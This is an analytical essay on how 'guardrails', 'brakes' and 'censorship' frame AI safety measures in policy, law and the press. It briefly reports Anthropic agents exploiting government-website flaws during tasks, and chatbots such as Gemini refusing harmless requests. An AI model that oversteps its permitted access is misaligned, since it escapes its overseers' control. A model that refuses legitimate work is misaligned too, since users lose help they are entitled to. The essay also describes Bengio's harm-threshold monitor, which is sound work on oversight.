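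*Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026) presents both sides of an argument among staff at the digital agency dxw about whether to drop the word. Those who wanted to drop it pointed out that an AI guardrail may be no more than a sentence in a prompt, which amounts to "asking the AI to behave". A steel barrier is fairly predictable and shows its damage after a crash, whereas nobody knows quite how likely the prompt is to fail. Those who wanted to keep the word replied that steel barriers corrode, that people climb over balcony rails, and that the word is too well established to get rid of.

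Highway engineers design guardrails for drivers who want to stay on the road. Someone who asks a chatbot for a weapon is trying to get past the safety measures, and will try again with different wording if the first attempt fails. "Guardrail" therefore suits accidents, such as a chatbot giving a depressed user bad advice, better than it suits deliberate misuse. A lock would be a closer comparison for misuse, and people already expect to replace locks when burglars learn to pick them.

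Coglianese and Crum's objection is about law more than software. A guardrail assumes a road whose course is already known, and once installed it works without further human attention. They think AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for regulators to know its course in advance. A rule that bans racial variables from a model, for example, may fail to prevent discrimination, because the model can pick up the same pattern from postal codes. They would rather require companies to keep AI on a "leash", meaning a legal duty to manage their own risks continuously under human oversight. Softky (2026), in *No Guardrails in the Ocean, No Safeguards for AI*, also thinks AI can easily get around rigid rules, but wants companies to adapt their guardrails.

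The leash metaphor is also awkward, because under this proposal the company that sells the AI also holds the leash. Coglianese and Crum's example of a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona also illustrates a risk of relying on human oversight, since the person on board to take over from the self-driving car was allegedly watching television on a phone.

### Brakes and the mountain road

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposed "safety brakes" for AI that runs power grids, water systems or city traffic. The government would decide which systems were risky enough to need them, require operators to build them in, and ensure that operators tested them regularly. These systems would run only in licensed data centres, which could apply the brakes as a second layer of protection. Microsoft compared them to the brakes on elevators, school buses and high-speed trains. GeekWire reported that the company's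 president, Brad Smith, told a Senate subcommittee that September that elevator brakes make people comfortable in tall buildings.

Elevator brakes encourage people to build taller buildings. Smith's brakes would likewise stop a machine in an emergency without slowing the companies developing more powerful ones, although "put the brakes on AI" often means slowing those companies. The comparison suits a shutdown mechanism well enough, but stopping is not always safe. Passengers in a halted elevator are stuck but alive, whereas halting a power grid would itself cause an emergency. The grid's "brake" would have to keep the electricity on while handing control to people or to a simpler system.

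The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses a driving metaphor to argue for more caution than Microsoft did. *AI development is like speeding in a car* (Lowey, 2024) reports an early version of it from a conference in Montreal. In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* (2025), Bengio asks readers to imagine driving with their families up a newly built mountain road in thick fog, with no signposts or guardrails and steep slopes on either side. Some people in the car are thinking of the money at the destination and want to "slam down the gas pedal". In *Introducing LawZero*, which announces a non-profit research organisation, Bengio adds that competition between companies and between countries pushes everyone to accelerate.

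Bengio wants guardrails of two sorts. Some are "societal", meaning rules and institutions. The other is a technical system called Scientist AI, which would try to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Before an AI agent carried out an action *a*, Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action was to cause harm, and would block it if

P(harm | *a*) > τ,

where τ is a risk threshold fixed in advance. This fits the metaphor better than most things that go by the name, since the monitor stands apart from the agent and interferes only past a certain point. The position of the rail is the value of τ. If it is very low the agent can do hardly anything, and if it is high the monitor lets real dangers through. Bengio calls the threshold "predetermined" but does not say who should determine it.

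The image of a car in fog supports slowing down more strongly than it supports guardrails. A sensible driver slows down in fog, and no crew can put up barriers ahead of a speeding car on a road that nobody has surveyed. Bengio's answer is that Scientist AI would supply headlights as well as guardrails. The image gives people who doubt that there is a cliff no reason to change their minds. In Montreal, Bengio granted that science could not yet settle whether there is one, and said only that there "might be a precipice behind that fog". The case for caution then rests on how bad the fall would be, since a driver with children in the car has reason to slow down even without being certain of a cliff.

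### Guardrails around what?

By autumn 2026, people were calling for guardrails on quite different things, and the word had also appeared in Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon.

In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) argue for guardrails on the use of AI because they think hard guarantees from the technology itself are "practically impossible". They built DBOT, a group of AI agents that values companies in the style of their New York University colleague Aswath Damodaran. Unlike Damodaran, DBOT may value the same company differently when nothing has changed. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7 per cent of their average. If the spread follows a bell curve, about one valuation in twenty would differ from the average by more than 14 per cent. Dhar and Sedoc could reduce this variation but not eliminate it. They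 conclude that regulators should decide how much variation is acceptable for each use. A financial product might have to disclose its expected spread, and a companion app might need age checks and a way to detect users at risk.

The proposal is practical, but variation is not the same as misalignment. A model could always refuse but word its refusals differently, and another could give the same harmful advice every time. Dhar and Sedoc open with Anthropic's disclosure that some of its agents had exploited flaws in government websites. An agent can do that during a legitimate task, so a rule about permitted uses would not obviously have prevented it.

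*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls for guardrails on the state. Londono argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers speech protected by the US constitution. This is close to Levitsky and Ziblatt's use of the word, in which officials are the drivers who might leave the road.

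Editorial writers generally use "guardrails" to mean laws that bind AI companies. Winnipeg Free Press' *Time for AI guardrails is right now* (2026) cites AI developers who had asked the US government and the United Nations to limit the pace and breadth of AI's growth, although a guardrail, unlike a speed limit or a brake, does not limit a car's speed. The Contrarian's *The Guardrails We Need, from a Governor and a National Security Icon* (2026) uses the word in its headline to cover two requests. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois asked for "thoughtful guardrails" that would benefit both industry and humanity, and the former ambassador Susan Rice asked for "very serious regulation".

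### Agreement on a word

A word this loose may help opponents act together, because politicians who would balk at "regulation" can support "guardrails", begin negotiating, and settle the details later. But vagueness probably doesn't explain why Smith endorsed in principle a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, in September 2023. Their plan already specified an independent oversight body and a licensing process for companies with high-risk systems.

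There is better evidence for the opposite danger, that people agree on the word but not on the policies it covers. Microsoft used the heading "Guardrails for the future" to introduce a plan that included licences for highly capable models. A 2026 commentary in the Washington Examiner called for "meaningful guardrails" without a licensing system, and pointed to voluntary guidelines and testing agreements instead. Supporters of guardrails therefore disagree about whether a company should need the government's permission to release a model, which is one of the most basic questions in AI policy. Likewise, a law of the kind the Winnipeg editorial envisions would probably enlarge the power that Londono wants to restrain. A poll that asked all these people whether AI needs guardrails would show agreement despite their differences over policy.

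These are a handful of texts, and a study of actual negotiations might find cases in which the shared word kept people negotiating. Still, agreement does not seem to require a shared word. The staff at dxw never settled whether to say "guardrails", but they agreed to tell clients that the agency would put controls in place and that the controls could fail.

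## How did safety training come to be called censorship?

Calling safety training "censorship" implies that someone is silencing someone else, an accusation that the word "guardrails" doesn't carry. Americans were accusing technology companies of censorship well before they were debating chatbots. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a newspaper story about a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son, and in January 2021 Twitter and Facebook suspended Donald Trump. Many conservatives concluded that the companies were suppressing their side, perhaps at the request of officials. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and gave internal documents about such decisions to journalists, who began publishing them that December, just as people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. The same month, Musk wrote on Twitter that there was a deadly danger in training AI to be "woke", which he equated with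 training it to lie.

### "Woke" training and the "thought police"

Musk repeated the charge on Fox News in April 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he planned to counter ChatGPT's alleged liberal bias with a "maximum truth-seeking AI" called TruthGPT. According to Gizmodo, Musk accused OpenAI, which he had co-founded, of "training the AI to lie". Business Report's *Elon Musk says his new AI will prioritise ‘maximum truth-seeking’* (2023) noted that the interview included no detailed examples.

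The Washington Times (2023) described chatbot exchanges that other conservatives had posted. In several, a chatbot refused to give one side of a dispute over a topic such as climate change or gender identity. In another, which spread widely, it would not say a racial slur even to save the world from nuclear devastation. The slur example is more absurd but less serious, because the user presumably knew the word already and the chatbot's bad reasoning hid nothing from them. A chatbot that refuses to set out the case for a lawful opinion withholds something from a reader who wants to understand that opinion.

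Musk's company xAI released Grok, its alternative to "woke" AI, in November 2023. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. This restriction was more plainly political than any Musk had described on Fox. xAI blamed an employee and soon removed the instruction.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies and sat on the board of Facebook's parent company, developed the complaint into an argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He concedes that no country allows all speech and that every platform will restrict some content, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a company has a system for blocking even the worst material, government agencies and activists will demand that it block more and more. He calls this slippery slope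 "not a fallacy" but "an inevitability", and says he watched it happen on social media. In his view, the same people are now applying the same concerns about hate speech and misinformation to AI under the name of "alignment". He asks whose values a model should be aligned with, and ends by urging readers not to "let the thought police suppress AI".

Andreessen believes the stakes are higher than on social media because AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". The New York Sun's *A ‘Hyper-Orwellian, China-Style, Social Credit System Nightmare’* quotes him calling censorship and political control of AI "a thousand times more dangerous" than the same things on social media.

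The Thought Police come from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which they hunt down citizens for their private opinions. The comparison with AI lacks such a victim. A social network silences the author of a post by deleting it, but when a model declines to write something, no author is silenced, so the people with a grievance are the readers. Andreessen treats the AI as the missing speaker by writing of "AI-generated speech and thought", although the same essay insists that AI is only mathematics and code and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

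Fortune (2023) pointed out the next day that Andreessen had cited no specific case of censorship in AI. The critic Alan Jacobs, in margin notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that people who worry about AI are often not the people who want speech codes. He also complained that Andreessen never asks whether AI will harm society, and treats "help" as a clear idea but "harm" as a suspect one. Jacobs answered the slippery-slope argument with the maxim that the abuse of a thing does not rule out its use, since otherwise we could have no laws.

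Some companies have since loosened their restrictions, which counts against the "inevitability" of the slippery slope. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on what users could post. The next month OpenAI revised its published rules for its models to emphasise "intellectual freedom". However, both changes came within weeks of Trump's return to office, which gives some support to another of Andreessen's worries, that companies adjust what people may read to suit whoever is in power.

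### Gemini, Congress and Paris

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot gave critics the example they had lacked when it responded to requests for pictures of historical figures with Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniform and American founding fathers of several races. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The company said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It said the model had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests.

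Only Gemini's refusals resemble censorship. Its pictures were a distortion, since it added something false that users had not asked for. Google was trying to correct an opposite error, because image generators tend to draw doctors and executives as white men unless developers correct for the training data. But users had good reason to be angry, because Google had altered Gemini's answers to serve a social aim without telling anyone, and had got the history wrong.

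Within weeks the episode reached Congress. On 2 March, Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to the conservative site NewsBusters' *Jordan Tells Google Parent Co. to Provide Info* (2024), Jordan asked for documents on whether the government had "coerced or colluded with" companies to censor lawful speech in AI, and for interviews with two directors who worked on Gemini and on "responsible innovation". Google had not mentioned any government officials in its public explanation of the episode.

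Jordan's committee was already investigating social media, and in May 2024 it published a staff report on the Biden White House's dealings with Facebook, Google and Amazon. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) summarises the finding that by the end of 2021 Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies in direct response to the administration's criticism. On 18 December 2024 the committee's staff made a similar argument about AI in *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which argued that the administration was trying to control AI to suppress speech. The report objected to foreign regulation and to federal funding for tools that detect misinformation. It recommended that the government stay out of companies' decisions about "misinformation" and "bias" in their models.

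Vice-President JD Vance made the argument in a speech at a Paris summit on 11 February 2025, which Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) reproduces in full. Vance promised that nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship", and mocked image generators for "trying to tell us that George Washington was black". He blamed "governments, businesses and nonprofit organizations" for the social agendas behind such pictures. Like Andreessen, he suspected that large companies ask for safety regulation because it protects them from competitors.

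Vance also distinguished between stopping a predator from reaching a child online and stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. Few people would dispute that distinction, but most safety training deals with neither case. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to spread a virus is withholding dangerous instructions, not blocking a predator or suppressing an opinion.

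A month later, Jordan wrote to sixteen companies. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* called the requests subpoenas, which are legal orders, but the House Judiciary Committee lists them on its *Letters* page, separately from its subpoenas. All sixteen companies had signed voluntary AI safety commitments that Biden's White House negotiated in 2023 and 2024. Musk's xAI had not signed them and did not get a letter.

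The requests were very broad. As quoted by Engadget, they covered communications about the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of anything that goes into or comes out of an AI model. Taken literally, that includes an official's discussion with Anthropic about biological weapons as well as one about political opinions. The requests also covered "algorithmic discrimination", which usually refers to software that treats people unfairly when it helps decide on jobs, loans or housing. A rule against rejecting loan applicants because of their race does not suppress anyone's opinion. The committee demanded the documents to find out whether officials had applied pressure, and it had not yet shown that they had.

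Jordan then turned to foreign governments. In November 2025 he subpoenaed OpenAI about its dealings with them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). He was concerned that European, British and Brazilian rules on disinformation and harmful content would limit what Americans could say or read. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) reported that in March 2026 he reminded ten companies, this time including xAI, that they had to hand over their communications with "foreign censors", among them the European Commission. The phrase treats it as settled that European regulation is censorship.

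### The case for the word

Andreessen and Vance had few examples, but there is a better case for calling safety training censorship than the one they made. A handful of companies train the models that hundreds of millions of people consult about politics, medicine and history. A search engine returns a list of pages, so a reader can at least see that sources disagree. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and the reader can't see what training has made it less likely to mention. Someone whose post disappears from a social network can notice, complain and post it elsewhere. When a developer trains a model to avoid an argument, the argument disappears from millions of conversations at once, without an author who can object to its removal.

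Officials can also influence these companies out of public view. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Jordan that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed the company for months to remove posts about Covid-19, including humour and satire. Zuckerberg called the pressure wrong but accepted that the company had made the decisions itself. An official would need to persuade far fewer people to change a chatbot's answers than to change what newspapers print.

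China's 2023 rules require the output of public chatbots to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A technical standard of February 2024 set a test for this. The developer prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of another 500 questions that it ought to answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question. DeepSeek's chatbot declined to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Developers train models to refuse such questions with the same techniques they use for questions about weapons. We therefore can't tell from the techniques whether a restriction is censorship, and have to ask who ordered it and what it keeps from people.

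### Which restrictions are censorship?

In ordinary English, to censor is to examine material and suppress what one finds objectionable, which a private body can do. From the 1930s to the 1960s, Hollywood studios cut their own films to comply with the Hays Code, and most people would call that censorship although no statute required it. American constitutional law uses a narrower meaning, because the First Amendment restrains governments and not companies.

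| Restriction | Does it violate the First Amendment? | Is it censorship in the ordinary sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A government forbids models to express a political opinion | Almost certainly, if the government is American | Yes |
| An official presses a company to suppress a lawful opinion | Yes if the official coerces, no if the official only persuades | Yes, if the company gives way |
| A company decides for itself which opinions its model will discuss | No | Sometimes |
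| A company's model refuses to help with a weapon | No | Only in the loosest sense |

Courts have long had to decide when government persuasion becomes coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent booksellers lists of objectionable books. The commission could not ban books, but its notices hinted at prosecution, and the police followed up on them. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court unanimously confirmed that officials may not use threats to make private companies punish speech on the government's behalf. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it did not decide whether the Biden administration had done this with social media companies, because it found that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

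By this test, the voluntary commitments look more like persuasion because they carried no penalty. Still, a company that expects regulation may not feel free to refuse. The same reasoning applies to Jordan. A committee that can issue subpoenas and describes moderation as censorship gives companies a reason to moderate less, whatever they would have chosen on their own.

A company's own choices are the hardest to classify. "Censorship" is a fair word, in the ordinary sense, when a chatbot won't argue for a mainstream position on immigration because its developer finds the position distasteful, but not when it declines to tell users how to vote, as a reference librarian would. People who object to a chatbot's slant can switch to another model, an option they wouldn't have under a state ban, but switching helps less when all the leading models have similar training and therefore similar gaps.

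The word "censorship" fits refusals about weapons least well, because the user wants instructions and the company isn't objecting to the user's opinions. Yet information about weapons can be part of public debate. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had written to criticise government secrecy. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material. The judge's order was censorship in the full legal sense, but many people would still have wanted it if the article had contained usable instructions for building a bomb. Defenders of safety training sometimes try too hard to show that a refusal isn't censorship, when they could argue that suppressing a few kinds of information is justified. Andreessen and Vance both accept that some restrictions are justified.

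### *Moody v. NetChoice*

Florida and Texas considered it censorship when large social networks removed or demoted posts, and in 2021 both states passed laws limiting the practice. The Supreme Court considered the laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a company that selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed is expressing itself, much like a newspaper editor. A state therefore can't interfere merely to impose what it regards as a better political balance.

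If the reasoning extends to chatbots, the First Amendment would protect a developer accused of censorship for training its model to avoid certain views, and a law requiring the model to be neutral would violate the developer's rights. That would make it harder for politicians to use state power against "woke" AI, though a government has more freedom to set conditions for the products it buys, as President Trump did in a July 2025 executive order.

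It is uncertain whether the reasoning extends that far. The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, dismissed the majority's remarks about feeds as non-binding. The majority also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the company's own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked what would happen if a company told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and left the tool to decide what was hateful. She did not think it obvious that a human being would then have made the expressive choice that the constitution protects.

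Chatbots make Barrett's question more pressing. A feed contains posts that people wrote, while a chatbot composes each reply on the spot, and nobody at the company reads it before the user does. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude looks fairly similar to the community standards that Kagan treated as evidence of editorial judgment, but a refusal to explain how to kill a Python process looks like a mistake that no editor intended. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old Character.AI user, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Developers may also hesitate to argue that a chatbot's words are their own speech, since that would make it harder to disown those words when they do harm.

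### The complaint from safety advocates

Some people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe also object, on historical grounds, to calling content restrictions safety. Andreessen writes that people concerned about hate speech introduced the term "alignment", but researchers who feared losing control of powerful AI had already been using it for years.

When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were the most discussed models, one writer complained that companies were blocking swear words and photorealistic faces, calling this "AI safety", and so teaching the public that safety means prudishness. The writer argued that people then dismissed the whole field, including its work on catastrophic risk. The writer suspected that the real motive was usually fear of lawsuits and thought companies should say so, because users resent "we would get sued" less than "we know what's best for you". Blocking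 outputs could also make a model seem safer than it was, by hiding from users what it could still produce.

Others in the same circle disagreed about how much this mattered. One strongly agreed with the original writer, saying that tens of millions of conservatives, centrists and libertarians already distrusted technology companies' moderation and would come to see safety research as a way to automate it. The original writer answered that the left had similar complaints, for example about filters that block sex education. A sceptic objected that a few hostile tweets did not show that the public confused the two kinds of safety, and that companies had practical reasons for restrictions, since users had already manipulated a GPT-3 bot into making violent threats. The sceptic added that wrongly blocking a model's sentence does less damage than wrongly deleting what a person wrote.

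The sceptic was right about the tweets, which the writer had picked from a search for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". But Andreessen's essay and Vance's speech later made much the same association the writer had feared. Andreessen presents hate speech and misinformation as the concern that "somewhat took over" the movement against killer AI, and Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech that also condemned censorship.

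The writer recommends leaving unwanted material out of the training data, where possible, instead of refusing requests for it, because refusals feel more oppressive. They do, but users who are refused at least know that the company is withholding something, and they can object or look elsewhere. If the model never learned the material, users get no such warning. Companies that choose their methods to avoid accusations of censorship may therefore end up with restrictions that are harder to detect.

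## How does the press describe safety measures?

Politicians such as Jordan and Vance reach much of the public through journalists, who can repeat the word "censorship", put it in quotation marks or choose another. The European Commission's research centre counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025 (JRC, 2025). Researchers have analysed such coverage for its topics, its tone, the risks it mentions and its metaphors for AI itself. Apparently nobody has counted the words journalists use for safety measures, so we don't know whether "guardrails" is more common in the news than "censorship", or which outlets prefer each word.

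### Topics, dangers and morals

In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) found 2,485 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence in five newspapers from 2009 to September 2018. They drew a sample of 399 with the same mix of newspapers and years. Three graduate students recorded each article's topics, tone, sources, risks and benefits. On a test batch of 40 articles, their reliability averaged 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

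Business was the main topic in about 35 per cent of the articles, and politics in 12 per cent. About 53 per cent mentioned a benefit of AI and 48 per cent a risk. Journalists cited people from companies in 65 per cent of the articles and scientists in 29 per cent. Two risk categories were metaphors, "runaway train" and "Pandora's box", and journalists wrote about these dangers more vaguely than about privacy or lost jobs. The students had no separate category for measures that make AI safer, which is understandable because few readers in 2018 had used a chatbot that refused to answer them.

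ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 changed press coverage of AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. The monthly average in this collection rose from 132 articles to 842.

The study used software to label 49,120 sentences about AI with "semantic frames", which are much narrower than the frames Entman described. A semantic frame is a type of situation with roles to fill. For instance, a sentence about artists warning against AI images belongs to the frame Warning, with the artists as the speaker. Between the two periods, the share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and Warning became three times as common relative to other frames. Because the software doesn't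 distinguish between AI as the danger and AI as the defence against it, two people also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase concerned fraud and other specific abuses, but sentences about unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled.

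The words that trigger these danger frames include "safe" as well as "risk" and "harm", so a sentence about making a chatbot safe can be counted as one about danger. Some of the apparent alarm may therefore be news about precautions. The readers' judgments are better evidence of alarm, though a sentence about a precaution usually mentions the danger too.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), the most recent of the large studies, has a similar problem. It covers 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and reduced it to a few keywords. Piper and Pearman then classified 13 keywords, including "risk", "ethics" and "safety", as signs of caution. An article that praised a new filter and an article that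 mocked a broken one could both receive the keyword "safety", and a language model, not the journalist, would have chosen that word.

North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5.0 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for negative tone. They attribute most of the extra caution to a generally negative tone in North American news, because 4,000 comparison articles that were not mainly about AI showed the same regional difference. But in their published prompts, they ask the models how an article represents AI, a question poorly suited to articles mainly about something else. The comparison articles also came from the same search for "AI", so they are not a sample of ordinary news. North American news may well be more negative in general, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

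### Left and right in American news

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) comes closest of any study to examining the press's language for safety measures, through a comparison of news sites by political leaning. It covers 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o identified the articles that reported effects of AI, summarised the harmful effects and sorted them into seven categories of risk. For the United States, the study grouped 7,893 articles by the political leaning of the site, as rated by the independent website Media Bias Fact Check.

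| Risk | Articles on left-leaning sites | Articles on right-leaning sites |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |

Left-leaning and right-leaning sites both reported on discrimination by AI, but they covered different cases. Right-leaning sites reported that Gemini had drawn the American founders as people of colour, and that moderation software flagged negative comments about women more readily than the same comments about men. Left-leaning sites reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. In the category of misuse, right-leaning sites warned that the government might "make AI woke" and so threaten free speech. Some of what a developer would call safety training is therefore classified in the data as misuse of AI.

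An example from a left-leaning site makes the opposite complaint, that ChatGPT relies on "crude guardrails that can be easily broken". Allaham and colleagues offer these phrases only as illustrations and do not count them, so the phrases do not show whether right-leaning journalists generally think that developers restrain their models too much and left-leaning ones too little. Some of the phrases may also be GPT-4o's own, since the researchers had it summarise the articles instead of extracting sentences. The right-leaning group is also small, at roughly 460 articles, and the collection leaves out most paywalled articles.

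### Metaphors for the machine

Linguists who study AI metaphors in newspapers have mostly asked what journalists compare AI to. *Conceptual Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence and AI Development in The Guardian Newspaper* (2025) is typical.

In 33 articles, the Guardian study identified more than 100 expressions that present AI as a human being, an animal or a natural force, and about 40 more that present its development as a war, a race, a conversation, a dance or a game. None of these categories is about restraining AI, though an animal metaphor could include a restraint such as a muzzle. Stanič's *The Metaphorical Conceptualisation of Artificial Intelligence* compares Italian journalism from 2025 with texts from 2006 or earlier, which mostly treated AI as a tool or a space and seldom as a person. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that comparisons with nuclear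 weapons were common in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between 2020 and 2023.

Even a very large study of the press can miss the metaphors for safety training because of their grammar. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* draws on 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets from 2022 to 2024, of which 1,631 were mainly about language models. About 45 per cent of these presented the model as an agent that does things, but only 8.8 per cent described it as having a mind. The study found such wording by picking out sentences in which a model is the grammatical subject, as in "ChatGPT refuses". A search of this kind would miss "Microsoft lobotomized Bing", where the model is the object, and most accusations about safety training have the same form.

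*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals and a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It identifies three debates, one of which is whether to slow AI development down or speed it up, which is what people argue about when they talk of brakes. The computer analysis identified topics but did not count particular metaphors.

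CSET's *Contending Frames*, from Georgetown University, searched articles about AI for set phrases such as "arms race" and "Sputnik moment". Researchers could use the same method to count uses of "guardrails", "muzzled" and "lobotomized". Interpreting each match would be harder. An article on AI and censorship might be about a government that uses AI to censor its citizens, and a journalist who writes "censorship" might be quoting Jordan or agreeing with him.

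*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker) analysed Swiss, German, British and American articles from the two years before ChatGPT, both by hand and by computer. The computer identified topics fairly reliably but often missed the position that a speaker took. It also overestimated the role of politicians, because it counted people whom an article named but did not quote. A useful study of words for safety measures would therefore need people to read at least a sample of the passages that software finds. It would also need rules for what counts as a metaphor. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) proposes a standard scheme for AI policy debates because earlier researchers have used inconsistent definitions.

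### One proposal in five headlines

Coverage of a single event allows a closer comparison, since all the writers had the same facts. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, proposed a policy under which steering a chatbot's answers towards undisclosed ideological aims could count as deceiving consumers. Reuters published Rozen and Godoy's *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (2026) that day, and PYMNTS published *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) on 2 July. Law360, a legal news service, published *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Techdirt published Mike Masnick's opinion piece *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) on 28 July.

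| Words in the headline | Who acts | What they do | Who suffers | Quotation marks or attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI bias safeguards" | AI companies | Protect people from biased answers | The people protected, if the safeguards go | No quotation marks. "FTC says" attributes the legal warning, but not the word "safeguards" |
| "Distorting AI Outputs" | AI companies, under pressure from states | Distort a chatbot's answers | People who rely on the answers | No quotation marks. "FTC Says" attributes the warning, but not the description of the act |
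| "Alleged Political Bias" | Nobody; the bias is simply "in" the chatbots | Nothing | Users whose politics the chatbots slight | No quotation marks. "Alleged" signals doubt without naming the accuser |
| "Too Woke" | The FTC | Decides which answers are acceptable | AI companies and their users | No quotation marks. Masnick mockingly attributes the judgment to the FTC |

The word "bias" has opposite roles in two of these headlines, a difference that a simple word count would miss. In the Reuters headline, companies are trying to prevent bias, and Rozen and Godoy explain that this means training a chatbot not to discriminate against groups of people. In the PYMNTS headline, the chatbots themselves may be biased.

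Law360's "FTC says" also covers only part of the headline's claim. Law360 attributes to the agency the view that distorting answers "won't fly", but assumes the disputed point, that obeying state laws distorts them. "FTC says state laws distort AI outputs" would have attributed that point to the agency. Reuters makes the opposite assumption in its headline, that the measures are safeguards. The FTC had itself written of outputs "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives". Yet in the summary below the headline, Law360 put the agency's milder phrase "alter or steer" in quotation marks and left "distorting" without them.

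PYMNTS had the most cautious headline of the four, but its article mostly quotes the FTC's statement and chairman, including the phrase "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". It quotes no critic of the proposal. Rozen and Godoy quote none either. They asked three AI companies for comment and got no immediate response, but they add that conservatives have been using federal power against chatbots they consider biased. The choice of sources can matter as much as the headline. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three American dailies, found that articles on AI tools were more positive when only the tools' developers or sellers discussed them.

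Counting words would be even more misleading for Masnick's "Too Woke" than for "bias". Masnick thinks the FTC has no business judging chatbots' opinions and uses the phrase to ridicule the agency, but a computer would probably group the headline with complaints about woke AI. Ludwig (2026) made the same criticism in *Trump's FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for "Woke AI"*, published in August on the progressive site Truthout, and put "Woke AI" in quotation marks. The subheading accuses the FTC of moving "to censor AI models", with no quotation marks around "censor". Ludwig thus turns the conservatives' charge of censorship against an agency that shares their complaint about "woke" training.

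Writers often put an opponent's word in quotation marks and use their own as plain description, as Ludwig does. Headlines about Bing Chat also differed over whether to put "lobotomized" in quotation marks. We can't tell from the five FTC headlines how common this habit is, because they are of interest for their differences and two of them belong to pieces that openly argue a case. A fair test would collect every headline about the proposal and separate news from opinion.

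### From the page to the reader

Article counts also don't show how many people read each story. The website of 100.7 MIX-FM, a radio station in Terre Haute, Indiana, ran the Reuters story under its original headline, so Reuters' word "safeguards" reached people who may never read Reuters itself. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 complete or near duplicates from their collection. This makes sense for a study of how journalists write, but a study of what the public sees should keep the copies and, if possible, weight them by how many people opened them.

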